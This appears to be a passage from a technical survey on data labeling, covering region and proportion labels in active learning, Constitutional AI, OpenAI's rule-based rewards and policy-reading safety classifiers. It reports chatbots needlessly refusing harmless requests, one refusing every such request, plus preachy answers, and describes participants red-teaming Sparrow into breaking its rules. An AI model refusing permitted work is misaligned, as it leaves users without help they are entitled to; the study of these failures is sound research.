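An algorithm can also divide up the whole dataset instead of building a group around one case. Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, did this with individual labels. Their method arranges the unlabeled cases in a tree of clusters, in which each cluster of similar cases splits into two smaller ones. A person labels a few random cases. If the labels within a cluster differ, the algorithm moves down to its two subclusters. If nearly all of them match, it requests few more labels there. When the labeling budget runs out, the algorithm gives every case the majority label of its cluster.

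One reason to label a whole region at once is that ordinary active learning can miss a group of cases entirely. It often requests labels for cases close to its current boundary between the classes, so if a small group elsewhere is missing from the first random sample, the algorithm may never request a label from that group. Dasgupta and Hsu give an example where such a learner ends up with a 5% error rate however many labels it gets, although a 2.5% error rate is possible.

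The savings can be large when clusters match classes. On 10,000 images of handwritten digits, 400 labels were enough to divide the images into 50 clusters whose majority labels were wrong for about 12% of the images. The errors were systematic because the clusters that remained mixed contained digits that look alike, such as 3s, 5s and 8s, and a majority vote gives all the minority digits in a cluster the same wrong label. After a little over 2,000 labels, a classifier trained only on individually labeled images near the decision boundary did better.

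Majority labels can also mislabel every case in a rare class, even when the method is good at finding rare cases. In a dataset of 43,500 space shuttle records with seven classes, the rarest with about six records, Dasgupta and Hsu's method found an example of every class after 880 labels, while random sampling needed more than 8,000. But if those six records share a cluster with a hundred ordinary ones, the final vote gives all six the ordinary label.

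A proportion label at least preserves the number of rare cases. If 50 of the 1,000 patients in a region have a disease, the majority label marks nobody as ill. A proportion label of 5% gives the training procedure a target of about 50 ill patients, although it doesn't identify them.

In 2018 Luo and Hauskrecht combined Dasgupta and Hsu's tree with proportion labels in a system called HALG. People need to know what is in a cluster to judge it, so HALG uses a rule learner to describe each cluster by ranges of feature values. It accepts a description if at least half of the cases that fit it belong to the cluster and at least half of the cluster fits it. This standard is loose enough that a doctor could give a sound estimate for the patients described even though nearly half of them are outside the cluster being labeled.

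### How HALR divides the data

Luo and Hauskrecht's next system, HALR, avoids that mismatch by splitting the data directly on feature values, so the description defines the region exactly. It works like a decision tree, but without individual labels to guide the splits.

HALR starts with one region that covers every case, and a person estimates the share of positives in it. For heart disease, this is the share of all patients who have it. From then on, the algorithm repeatedly chooses a region to split. It gives each region a score equal to the number of labels it would expect to get wrong by guessing. If a region has $n$ cases and a share $\mu$ of them are positive, the algorithm imagines labeling each case positive with probability $\mu$. It can make two kinds of mistake, calling a negative case positive or a positive case negative, and each has probability $\mu(1-\mu)$. The expected number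 of wrong labels is therefore

$$E = 2\mu(1-\mu)\,n$$

HALR splits the region with the highest score. A region of 1,000 cases at 30% positive scores 420. A region of 500 cases at 50% positive has cases that are harder to guess, but it scores only 250 because it has fewer of them.

HALR then considers two ways to split the region. It finds the first by clustering the region's cases into two groups by similarity and choosing the feature value that best separates the groups. It finds the second by predicting a class for each case with the current classifier and choosing the feature value that best separates the predicted classes. HALR tries both splits and keeps the one that turns out to separate the classes better, so an early split can take two questions. Once the classifier-based splits are consistently better, HALR stops using clustering.

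For each split it tries, HALR asks the person for the proportion label of only one of the two new regions. It infers the other by subtraction, since the positives in the two parts must add up to the positives in the whole. If $L$ and $R$ are the left and right parts,

$$\mu_R = \frac{n\mu - n_L\mu_L}{n_R}$$

Finally, HALR retrains the classifier. It draws five to ten random labels for each case, each positive with a probability equal to the proportion label of the case's region. In a region labeled 5%, most positive labels go to the wrong cases. The classifier can still learn from differences between regions, because features that are common in a region labeled 60% and rare in one labeled 10% appear with positive labels more often. But it learns nothing about which cases within a region are positive, so HALR keeps splitting regions until they are nearly pure.

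### What a wrong estimate does

Suppose HALR splits the region of 1,000 cases, 300 of them positive, into a left part of 400 and a right part of 600. The person says 60% of the left part are positive. That accounts for 240 of the 300 positives, so the remaining 60 are on the right, where they make up 10% of the cases.

HALR measures the benefit of a split with the Gini index, $2\mu(1-\mu)$, which is the expected share of wrong labels in a region. Before the split it is $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$. Afterward it is 0.48 on the left and 0.18 on the right, and the average weighted by size is

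$$0.4 \times 0.48 + 0.6 \times 0.18 = 0.30$$

One answer has cut the expected number of wrong labels from 420 to 300. The left part now scores 192 and the right part 108, so if these are the only two regions, HALR will split the left one next.

A person who estimates a percentage will rarely hit it exactly, and the inferred half absorbs the error. If 60% is the correct answer, other answers have these effects:

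| Estimate for the left 400 | Inferred share of the right 600 | Apparent Gini index after the split |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16.7% | 0.37 |
| 60% (correct) | 10.0% | 0.30 |
| 70% | 3.3% | 0.21 |
| 80% | −3.3% | Undefined |

An answer of 80% is impossible, because it implies 320 positives on the left when there are only 300 in total, so the team at least learns that one of the two estimates is wrong. An answer of 70% is worse in one respect, because the team has no such sign of an error. It also makes the split look more successful than it was. HALR would estimate 39 wrong labels on the right instead of 108, and would be slower to return to that region, which contains 60 positive cases.

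The size of the inferred error depends on the relative sizes of the two parts. An error of 10 percentage points on the left becomes an error of $10 \times n_L/n_R$ points on the right, in the opposite direction. With 400 cases on the left and 600 on the right, that is 6.7 points. If the person judged a part with 800 cases and HALR inferred the proportion for the other 200, the inferred error would be 40 points. Asking the person about the smaller part would keep the inferred error below the person's own error.

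Errors in the first estimate also carry over. If the person had estimated the share in the whole dataset at 40% and then correctly answered 60% for the left part, HALR would calculate 26.7% for the right part instead of the correct 10%.

### Results on public datasets

Luo and Hauskrecht tested HALG on nine classification tasks, including spam, diabetes and wine quality. They allowed up to 200 questions and averaged the results over 20 random splits of the data. They compared HALG with RIQY, hierarchical sampling and DWUS, an ordinary active learner that asks about individual cases that are uncertain and typical of the data. HALG had the highest AUC on most of the datasets. It did especially well on three datasets where one class made up 93% to 95% of cases. Hierarchical sampling failed completely on these three, which Luo and Hauskrecht attribute to its use of majority labels.

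In a later comparison on 16 datasets, HALR ranked first or tied for first on 15. With fewer than ten questions, asking about regions generally produced better classifiers than asking about individual examples. HALR was also at a disadvantage because it began with no individual labels, while DWUS, RIQY and hierarchical sampling began with labels for 1% to 2% of the data.

RIQY also uses questions about groups, but its average rank in the later comparison was 2.1, the same as that of DWUS, while HALR's was 1.2. Questions about groups are therefore not enough to explain HALR's results. Much of its advantage seems to come from dividing the whole dataset into regions, which RIQY does not do.

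The exception among the 16 datasets was hill-valley, where similar cases do not tend to belong to the same class. HALR came fourth there and DWUS first, because HALR's early splits followed clusters unrelated to the classes. Dasgupta and Hsu had a milder form of this problem with newsgroup posts. Clusters based on raw word counts matched the topics poorly, so the researchers had to represent the text differently before clustering it.

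To reduce this risk, Luo and Hauskrecht developed HALOR, which grows several trees at once and starts each with a different feature. It came third on hill-valley and slightly behind HALR overall, but its questions are much simpler because each tree stays shallow. On three datasets with 100 to 167 features, its descriptions used fewer than 5% of the features. HALG's descriptions used between 11% and 66%, depending on the dataset.

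### The simulated annotator

In all of these experiments, programs answered the questions in place of people. To label a region, Luo and Hauskrecht's program counted the true labels of the cases inside it and reported the exact proportion. Rashidi and Cook had used the same method. Du and Ling trained a model on each complete dataset, including the true labels, and had it answer the questions. The experiments therefore measure how much a classifier can learn from nearly perfect answers, but they don't test whether people can give such answers.

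The closest thing to a test with people is a remark by Du and Ling that the experts they talked to, in heart disease and used-car sales, found general questions intuitive and easy to understand. The experts sometimes had to answer with low certainty.

Du and Ling tested AGQ with noisy answers. When they randomly raised or lowered each probability by up to 10%, AGQ did about as well as before on 13 of the 14 datasets. It did worse on five datasets with changes of up to 20%, and on twelve with changes of up to 50%. These results suggest that AGQ can tolerate small random errors, but they don't show how it handles consistent bias. For example, a cardiologist who mostly sees referred patients might overestimate the rate of heart disease in every group. The test also doesn't cover the errors that HALR passes on by subtraction, because AGQ never infers one answer from another.

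The experiments also assumed that every question takes the same effort to answer. Luo and Hauskrecht acknowledge that the effort could differ in practice, and that a group question may be easier than an individual one for medical records "but not for images". If AGQ needs 36% fewer questions, it saves time only when a group question takes less than about 1.6 times as long as an individual one.

How long a question takes to answer depends on what the person already knows. *Learning of classification models from group-based feedback* (Luo, 2020) describes Luo and Hauskrecht's approach, in which the annotator judges a group from its description alone, without seeing any of its cases. An experienced doctor may be able to do this for women in their forties with a certain kind of chest pain. Someone on a support team doesn't have that kind of knowledge about short messages from customers refunded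 this week. To estimate the share of complaints among 400 of these messages to within ten percentage points, that person would have to read about 75. The team would then have 75 instance labels, which it could use to train the classifier directly.

### Simpler answers

If people are bad at percentages, the algorithm can ask for something easier. In *Asking Generalized Queries to Ambiguous Oracle*, Du and Ling called their earlier assumption about the answers "often too stringent" and proposed that the expert say only whether at least one case in the group is positive. Laboratories do the same when they pool samples from several patients and run one test on the mixture. This approach works best for small groups and rare classes. If 10% of cases are positive, a random group of ten has a 65% chance of containing at least one, and a group of 400 almost always does.

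*Active Learning with Simple Questions* studies the theory of a stricter question, whether every case in a region has a given label. Such questions can require far fewer answers than labeling cases one at a time. For example, a person labeling 1,024 cases in random order would need about 512 labels on average to find the only positive one. If the person could instead say whether a whole set is negative, ten questions would be enough, because each answer rules out half of the remaining cases.

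The most useful sets may be hard to describe, so the paper examines the tradeoff between the number of questions and the complexity of the regions. It measures complexity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of regions can separate in every possible way. Ranges on a line have a VC dimension of 2, because with three points no single range can include the outer two and leave out the middle one. With more complex families of regions, an algorithm can ask fewer questions, but a person may struggle to understand the regions.

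*Hierarchical Active Learning With Qualitative Feedback on Regions* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2023) replaces the percentage with a qualitative answer, which can still be informative. Suppose the person in the earlier example says only that more than half of the left 400 cases are positive. Then more than 200 of the 300 positives are on the left, and fewer than 100 are among the 600 cases on the right. This puts the share of positives on the right below 17%, a range that includes the true figure of 10%. A confident but mistaken answer of 70% for the left would have produced an estimate of 3.3% for the right.

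### Regions of an image

Image segmentation assigns a class, such as road, car or pedestrian, to every pixel, and a region here is a visible patch of the picture. Software can divide an image into superpixels, small patches of neighboring pixels with similar colors, and a person gives each patch one label. If an image of two million pixels has 2,000 superpixels, each label covers about 1,000 pixels.

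This avoids the main problem with proportion labels, since the annotator sees everything the label will apply to. Luo and Hauskrecht's doubts about images concern a different task, in which each case is a whole image and the person has to judge a group of them from a list of feature values. Superpixels still produce errors at the edges of objects. If a patch contains the edge of a gray road and part of a gray sidewalk, the label "road" will be wrong for the sidewalk pixels.

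Some work on images uses the name "region-based active learning" for a different procedure. The algorithm selects a patch predicted to be informative, and a person then marks the class of every pixel in it, usually by tracing outlines. This can save labor by letting the person skip the easy parts of the picture. But the algorithm only chooses where to label, and no single label has to cover a mixture of cases.

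## Written principles and rules applied by a language model

Someone who gives one answer for a whole region is judging cases they have not read. A language model can read every case, so the person only has to write down what to look for. Anthropic and OpenAI have both built training methods on this idea. Anthropic began with a short list of broad principles, while OpenAI preferred narrow statements that a model can check one at a time.

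### Sparrow's 23 rules

DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow had written rules, but people still judged whether it followed them. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) broke the goal of helpful, correct and harmless conversation into 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice." A paid participant read one rule, tried to talk the chatbot into breaking it, and then recorded whether it had. The researchers used these records to train a reward model that estimates the probability that the chatbot broke a given rule in a conversation. They then trained Sparrow by reinforcement learning, using this model and a second reward model trained on people's choices between answers. After this training, participants got Sparrow to break the rule they were targeting in only 8% of conversations.

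This saved little labor, because people judged every training conversation. But it tested whether specific rules work better than a general one. Raters checked 1,078 conversations against the specific rules about harm and against a general rule, "Do not make statements that could be considered harmful." On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.53 on whether the chatbot had broken any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general one.

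A classifier that judged one rule at a time also needed less data. Trained on half of the conversations, it detected rule-breaking with an AUC of 0.81, while a classifier trained only on "safe" and "unsafe" labels reached 0.77 with all of them.

The general rule was still useful for finding gaps in the specific rules. When participants tried to break the general rule, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained a harm that none of the specific rules covered.

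### How Constitutional AI works

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human judgments of harm with those of a model applying written principles. They wanted to reduce the labor of labeling, since reinforcement learning from human feedback typically uses tens of thousands of labels. They also argue that nobody can read that many labels and summarize what they teach, while a short list of principles is readable by anyone. Like coded rules, principles are easy to edit. The researchers also wanted to fix Anthropic's earlier chatbot, which often shut down sensitive conversations because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers.

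The first stage starts with a chatbot trained only to be helpful, which will often go along with a harmful request. The researchers give it such a request, then ask it to criticize its own answer using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and to rewrite the answer. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the chatbot recommends an app. In its critique, it describes this as an invasion of privacy, and in its revision, it advises against the idea and mentions the legal risk.

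Bai and colleagues ran four rounds of revision for each of 182,831 requests. People had written 42,496 of the requests, and a language model had written the rest. They then trained a fresh language model on all the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

The second stage is the same as standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, except that a model compares the answers for harmfulness. The newly trained chatbot generates two answers to each request. A separate language model, the grader, receives both answers and another randomly drawn principle. One such principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The grader assigns each answer a probability of being the better one, and these probabilities are used as the label.

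A probability is more informative than a bare choice. Let $t$ be the probability that the grader gives to answer $y_1$. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model's loss is lowest when its scores for the two answers differ by

$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

If $t$ is 0.8, the best gap between the scores is about 1.4. If the label only marks $y_1$ as the winner, $t$ is 1 and no gap is large enough, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Bai and colleagues got much better results with probabilities than with labels that only marked the winner.

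The researchers also had the grader write out its reasoning first, but it then usually assigned near certainty to one answer. At $t = 0.99$ the best gap is 4.6, and chatbots trained on such labels gave more extreme answers. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which keeps the best gap at or below 0.4, led to better behavior.

The grader replaced human labels only for harmlessness. For helpfulness, Bai and colleagues kept 135,296 human comparisons, and they trained one reward model on both these and the grader's 182,831 comparisons. At the prices Lambert estimated for 2026, that many comparisons would cost at least $183,000 from people and less than $1,900 from a model.

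### What the constitution achieved

Crowdworkers compared the finished chatbots by talking with two at a time and picking the better answer at each step. They found the constitutional version significantly more harmless than a chatbot trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and not much less helpful. It was also almost never evasive.

Part of this advantage probably comes from a change of instructions. When Anthropic collected the human labels, it asked crowdworkers only to pick the more harmless answer, and an evasive answer is harmless. In the final tests, crowdworkers were told to prefer an answer that explained its objection over an equally harmless one that dodged the question. This change makes the result less convincing as a comparison of human and model judges, but it does show why easy editing matters, since the human labels were out of date by the time of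 the tests.

Training for too long made the chatbot preachy. It could answer harmful requests too harshly, or add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers. Bai and colleagues rewrote some of the principles to discourage accusatory answers, which seemed to help.

The exact principles may have mattered less than expected. Using more of them did not raise the harmlessness scores of the revised answers, although using all 16 in the second stage made the reward model more robust. The critiques were often inaccurate, and skipping them made no noticeable difference to the scores of large models. These results suggest that the method relied heavily on what the model had already learned about harm, and that the principles mostly prompted it to use that knowledge.

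If so, the method should improve as models do. Bai and colleagues tested this with 438 pairs of answers, many of them chosen to be difficult. Larger models picked the better answer more often, and when they wrote out their reasoning, they came close to reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

### OpenAI's objection to general principles

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, objected that a principle like "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model much discretion to decide what is harmful. Some of Anthropic's 16 principles targeted particular harms, but many were general and similar to each other. A company that releases a chatbot needs to specify which requests the chatbot should refuse and in what style.

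People also struggle with loose instructions. For messages about self-harm in one of OpenAI's experiments, some annotators favored answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere.

Mu and colleagues' alternative, rule-based rewards, starts from a detailed policy that sorts requests into types and sets an ideal response for each. A request for criminal advice should get a "hard refusal", in which the chatbot briefly apologizes and says it can't help. Someone who mentions wanting to hurt themselves should get a "soft refusal", in which the chatbot also acknowledges the person's feelings and encourages them to seek help. The chatbot should comply with harmless requests, including those that only look dangerous, such as a request to classify a hateful message.

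The researchers then broke the policy down into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". They had noticed that language models are more accurate when they answer narrow questions like these than when they rate an answer against a long policy. Ranking rules specify which combinations of propositions are better. For a hard refusal, a polite refusal ranks above one that scolds the user, and both rank above an answer that provides the forbidden content.

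### Scoring a refusal

The grader reads a request $p$ and an answer $c$ and estimates the probability that each proposition is true. Each of these probabilities is a feature, $\phi_i(p,c)$. The reward for the answer is

$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

where $R_{\text{rm}}$ is the score from an ordinary reward model trained on human judgments of helpfulness, and $w_i$ is the weight of feature $i$.

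Suppose someone asks for a program that steals passwords, and the system uses three propositions, with hypothetical weights of 1 for "refuses", −2 for "judgmental" and −3 for "disallowed content".

| Answer | Refuses | Judgmental | Disallowed | Helpfulness score | Rule score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| "I won't help. You should be ashamed." | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
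| The program | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.0 | −2.7 | −0.7 |

The helpfulness score alone would put the program first. With the rule score added, the three answers are in the right order, but the scolding refusal beats the program by only 0.2. The method fits the weights by minimizing a hinge loss, which asks for a margin of at least 1 between any two answers that the ranking rules separate:

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \text{average of } \max\bigl(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{tot}}(\text{better})\bigr)$$

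The polite refusal scores 1.7 and 1.9 higher than the other two, so those pairs add nothing to the loss. The third pair adds $1 - 0.7 + 0.5 = 0.8$. If the weight on disallowed content changes from −3 to −4, the program's total falls to −1.6, the margin grows to 1.1, and the loss is zero.

For each of about 6,700 requests, a language model wrote four answers with specified traits, for example one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with the forbidden content. The ranking rules determine the order of the four answers from these traits, so nobody has to rank them by hand. The full system has 18 to 23 features for each type of response, and fitting the weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

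In Constitutional AI, the grader's judgments train a reward model, which then scores the chatbot's answers. Mu and colleagues skip this step because a reward model can fail to learn some of the instructions behind its training data. If their chatbot refuses a harmless request during training, the rule score penalizes the refusal directly.

### Rule-based rewards against human safety labels

Mu and colleagues compared three chatbots trained on the same helpfulness data. The first had no other training. The second was also trained on human safety labels, for which experienced annotators rated four answers to each request on a scale of 1 to 7. The third also used rule-based rewards. Researchers on the team judged the chatbots' responses to 283 requests that should be answered and 70 that should be refused, without seeing which chatbot wrote each response.

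| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rule-based chatbot has the highest F1 score, but it is less safe than the one trained on human labels. F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so it gives equal weight to harmful answers and needless refusals. The chatbot with no safety training also has a higher F1 than the one trained on human labels, even though the latter was the only one of the three that never produced disallowed content. A company that worries more about harmful answers than about needless refusals could reasonably choose the human labels.

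The first column also overstates every chatbot's safety because it includes answers to harmless requests. A better test of safety used 790 real user requests that a moderation model had flagged as unsafe. According to OpenAI's grader, 69.3% of the helpfulness-only chatbot's answers were free of disallowed content, compared with 96.0% for the rule-based chatbot and 99.8% for the one trained on human labels. On two other automated checks, the gap between the last two chatbots was 3.1 and 3.6 points. Across the three checks, the rule-based chatbot would give roughly 31 to 38 more harmful answers per 1,000 unsafe requests than the one trained on human labels.

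In return, it would refuse about 120 fewer of every 1,000 harmless requests like those in the human evaluation. Those requests were unusually hard, though, so the difference on everyday requests is probably smaller. Many came from a test made up of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program).

Developers can also combine rules with human labels. In a test with smaller chatbots, adding rule-based rewards to a reward model trained on human safety labels cut needless refusals by 16 percentage points. Adding them to a reward model trained on outdated safety labels made the chatbot safer and cut needless refusals by 10 points.

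### The human work that remained

Rule-based rewards needed far fewer labeled examples. Mu and colleagues labeled 518 completions by hand to adjust the wording of the grader's prompts. The human-label approach involved more than 23,000 ratings, and by their count, Sparrow had used over 14,000 annotated conversations.

The number of completions understates the researchers' work, because they judged many propositions true or false for each one. If they considered only the propositions that the system uses for each type of request, they made about 7,600 of these judgments. They also had to write the policy, the propositions and the grader's prompts, and they relied on a reward model trained on human judgments of helpfulness.

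To test human labels with a similar amount of labeling, Mu and colleagues cut the human safety data to 518 completions and trained a smaller chatbot on it. They report that it performed slightly worse on both safety and needless refusals. Its combined score was 81.5, compared with 85.7 for a chatbot of the same size trained with all the human data and 94.1 for one trained with rule-based rewards. They suspect that a reward model cannot learn from so few examples which requests should be refused and which should be answered. They call the comparison a ballpark estimate, partly because different people labeled the two sets.

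The first chatbot trained on the full set of human labels refused every harmless request in the evaluation. The annotation instructions called for varied answers but didn't specify how often to include a bad refusal of a harmless request. Only a third of the harmless requests came with one, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and the reward model learned to score refusals almost as highly as helpful answers.

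The researchers repaired the data by replacing one answer to each harmless request with a refusal from a list of about 50. The table shows results for the model trained on the repaired data, which still refused 15% of harmless requests. Annotators had judged individual answers as instructed, but nobody had controlled the mix of cases they saw. Better-balanced data might have narrowed the gap with rule-based rewards.

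Rules also need several rounds of correction. Mu and colleagues ran the grader on the labeled completions, looked at its mistakes, reworded the prompts and tried again. They expect the method to be harder to use where quality is hard to break down into simple statements, as with a good essay.

### Why the grader's quality matters

A written rule saves labor only if the model doing the grading can apply it. Mu and colleagues tested graders of four sizes against their hand labels. Average accuracy on the propositions rose from 44% for the smallest, below the 50% expected from random guessing, to 68%, 75% and finally 94% for the largest, which was comparable in size to GPT-4. The largest grader was over 99% accurate on insults and threats but only 83% accurate on whether an answer fully complied with a request. Accuracy on new material could be lower, because the researchers had used these labels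 to adjust the prompts.

If errors were independent, a grader with 94% accuracy would judge all 15 propositions for a hard refusal correctly less than 40% of the time. But a small mistake about one feature rarely outweighs the rest of the weighted sum, so with the largest grader, the total reward placed a worse answer above the ideal refusal in only 0.3% of comparisons.

Weak graders made most of their mistakes on harmless requests. With the smallest grader, the reward was higher for a worse answer than for the ideal one in 33% of comparisons on harmless requests, but in only 5% on requests that called for a hard refusal. The chatbots learned this systematic error. Those trained with smaller graders were about as safe as the others but refused more harmless requests, which a developer who measured only safety would not have noticed.

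### Classifiers that read a policy

OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* states that the company had used the method since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini. Anthropic still trains its models with a constitution, and the 2026 version explains the reasons behind its principles.

Developers also use written policies to filter content after training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts two ways to build such a filter. The traditional way is to train a classifier on thousands of labeled examples. The classifier isn't given the policy the labelers followed, so it has to infer the policy from the examples. The gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take both the policy and the content as input and write out their reasoning before classifying the content. A gaming forum could supply its own definition of cheating, and the support team could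 supply its definition of a complaint. Either could change its definition later without retraining the model.

Human labels still shaped these models, which are a public version of Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching expert judgments on how a policy applied to particular cases. The models therefore learned from the experts' labels how to apply policies in general, so a team with a new policy can use them without paying for its own labels.

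In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), each model judged content under several policies at once, and a case counted as correct only if every verdict was right. The larger safeguard model got 46.3% of cases right, compared with 32.5% for the model OpenAI built it from, 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5 and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner.

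OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends considering them for more complex risks. Collecting that many labels is worthwhile only for a very important policy that changes slowly. OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard when a harm is new, rules change quickly or examples are scarce.

Reading a policy for every case also takes a lot of time and computing power. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of OpenAI's total computing. To reduce this, the company first runs small, fast classifiers, trained on labels, to find content on a sensitive topic such as biology, and uses Safety Reasoner only on what they flag. Safety Reasoner doesn't check anything the classifiers miss, so OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, even if that causes false alarms.

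Several systems from 2026 try to apply written policies faster or more flexibly. *LPG* (2026) reports that filters that write out their reasoning run more than ten times slower than other filters, which is too slow for live moderation. It proposes condensing the reasoning into a few internal steps instead of text. *SingGuard* (2026) handles images as well as text, and its operator can narrow, expand or replace the policy while the system is in use. *AdaGuard* (2026) checks the recorded actions of AI agents against a user's rules and identifies any rules the actions broke. Its 4-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, judged whether a violation had occurred with 89.3% accuracy on one benchmark and 71.8% on another. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) gave developers ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for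 gpt-oss-safeguard.

Naming exactly which rules a conversation breaks is much harder than deciding whether it breaks any. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies, which average about 20 rules each. Language models produced most of the material, and experts reviewed it in two rounds. The best of the 15 models tested, GPT-5.5, found the exact set of broken rules in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone. That score could still reflect high accuracy on individual rules, because a model that judged each of 20 rules with 97% accuracy would get them all right about 54% of the time if its errors were independent.

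GPT-5.5's score fell to 35.3% when some rules changed the effect of others. In one example, a rule requires the chatbot to make clear that its guidance is not legal advice. An exception waives this requirement for a user under deadline pressure, but the chatbot must then tell the user to stop collecting data until lawyers approve. Here the grader must work out which rules apply before checking them, so asking about each rule separately is not enough.

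The score dropped to 12.9% when Zhang and colleagues rewrote the policies in terms of invented concepts. Real policies rarely use such concepts, but the test prevents a model from relying on what it already knows about safety. A model may therefore seem to apply a policy well mainly because the policy agrees with common ideas of harm. A company whose rules differ from those ideas would need to label some of its own cases to check whether the model follows the rules as written.

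## Labeling cases one by one, and how many labels a set of rules is worth

A company that labels some of its own cases to check a rule or policy could use the same labels to train a classifier and do without the rule. Whether it should do so depends on how many labels the classifier needs to perform as well as the rules. Estimates range from about twenty to several thousand.

### The case for instance labels

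People can often recognize a case without being able to state a rule for it. An employee who reads "Fine, keep the money" can tell that the customer is unhappy, but the message contains no angry words, and a rule that searched for "fine" would mostly find satisfied customers. By labeling the message, the employee passes on a judgment that would be hard to write as code or as a principle.

A wrong instance label also affects only one message, and people who write rules still need some hand labels to check those rules. *Cheap Learning* (Castro-González, Chung and colleagues, 2024) recommends weak supervision to social scientists as one of three methods that need little labeled data, but it still describes a good labeled test set as essential.

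They also point out that many social science projects don't need a classifier, because the texts researchers label for training are already enough to answer the question. A historian with 2,000 letters could label them all in about 11 hours, at 20 seconds each.

Labeling takes more work than reading the texts, however. Someone has to recruit and train the labelers, who then have to agree on what the categories mean. Leading journals often expect several people to label each text, and if three people spend 20 seconds each, a text takes a minute of labor.

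### When a rule pays for itself

Lawmakers face a similar choice between rules, such as "drive no faster than 55 miles per hour," and what lawyers call standards, such as "drive at a reasonable speed." *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyzes the costs of each. Rules usually cost more to create, because someone has to work out in advance what to allow. Standards usually cost more to apply, because drivers have to guess what a court would call reasonable, and the court has to decide again for each driver. A rule therefore costs less overall when similar cases come up often.

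Kaplow treats the level of detail as a separate question, since a rule can be crude or full of exceptions. Lawmakers can reduce over-inclusion and under-inclusion by writing a more detailed rule, but that takes more work.

Labeling cases one at a time resembles applying a legal standard, because the labeler decides what counts as a complaint only on seeing the message. But a court has to keep judging cases for as long as the law stands, while a labeler can stop after a thousand or so and leave the rest to a classifier. Hand labeling and coding rules are both upfront work, so a large number of future messages doesn't favor either one. The choice depends instead on the crossover point, which is the number of hand labels at which a classifier trained on them alone matches one trained with the rules.

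Let $C$ be the crossover point, $s$ the number of seconds it takes to label a case, and $T$ the hours that people spend writing and checking the rules. If the rules replace all $C$ labels, they save time when

$$T < \frac{C \times s}{3600}$$

If the crossover point is 1,000 labels and each label takes 20 seconds, labeling takes about 5.6 hours. Participants in the Snorkel user study spent two and a half hours writing labeling functions, and labeling 100 messages to check them would add another 33 minutes. The rules would then take about three hours and save about two and a half. But if the crossover point is 100, labeling takes only 33 minutes, the same time the team would need just to check its rules.

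| Crossover point | 5 seconds per label | 20 seconds per label | 2 minutes per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 minutes | 33 minutes | 3.3 hours |
| 500 | 42 minutes | 2.8 hours | 16.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 1.4 hours | 5.6 hours | 33.3 hours |
| 5,000 | 6.9 hours | 27.8 hours | 166.7 hours |

Rules that take three hours to write are worthwhile wherever the table shows more than three hours of labeling. They are therefore more likely to be worthwhile for medical records and other long documents. This comparison assumes that rule writers and labelers are paid the same. If the rule writer earns twice as much, three hours of rule-writing costs as much as six hours of labeling. At 20 seconds per label, the rules would then not be worthwhile even with a crossover point of 1,000 labels, which take about 5.6 hours.

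### Ten labels per class

Weak supervision methods often use hundreds or thousands of hand labels for validation (choosing training settings and deciding when to stop), even when they appear to need none for training. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) noticed this in *Weaker Than You Think* and asked what would happen if researchers removed those labels or trained on them instead.

They used eight datasets from WRENCH, a standard benchmark for weak supervision that comes with coded rules. The tasks include sorting news by topic, judging reviews and finding names in text. On each dataset they trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, with five methods. The simplest trains directly on the rules' labels. Two others learn to give suspicious labels less weight or to correct them. The last two use the classifier's own predictions as new labels as it improves.

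Without hand labels for validation, none of the five methods reliably did better than the raw rules. Choosing settings by validating on labels from the rules was no better than choosing them at random.

This happens because RoBERTa has already learned a lot about language in pretraining. Early in training on the rules' labels, it picks up broad patterns, and its predictions can be more accurate than those labels. If training goes on too long, it also learns the rules' mistakes. Training has to stop before that happens, and labels that contain the same mistakes can't be used to decide when.

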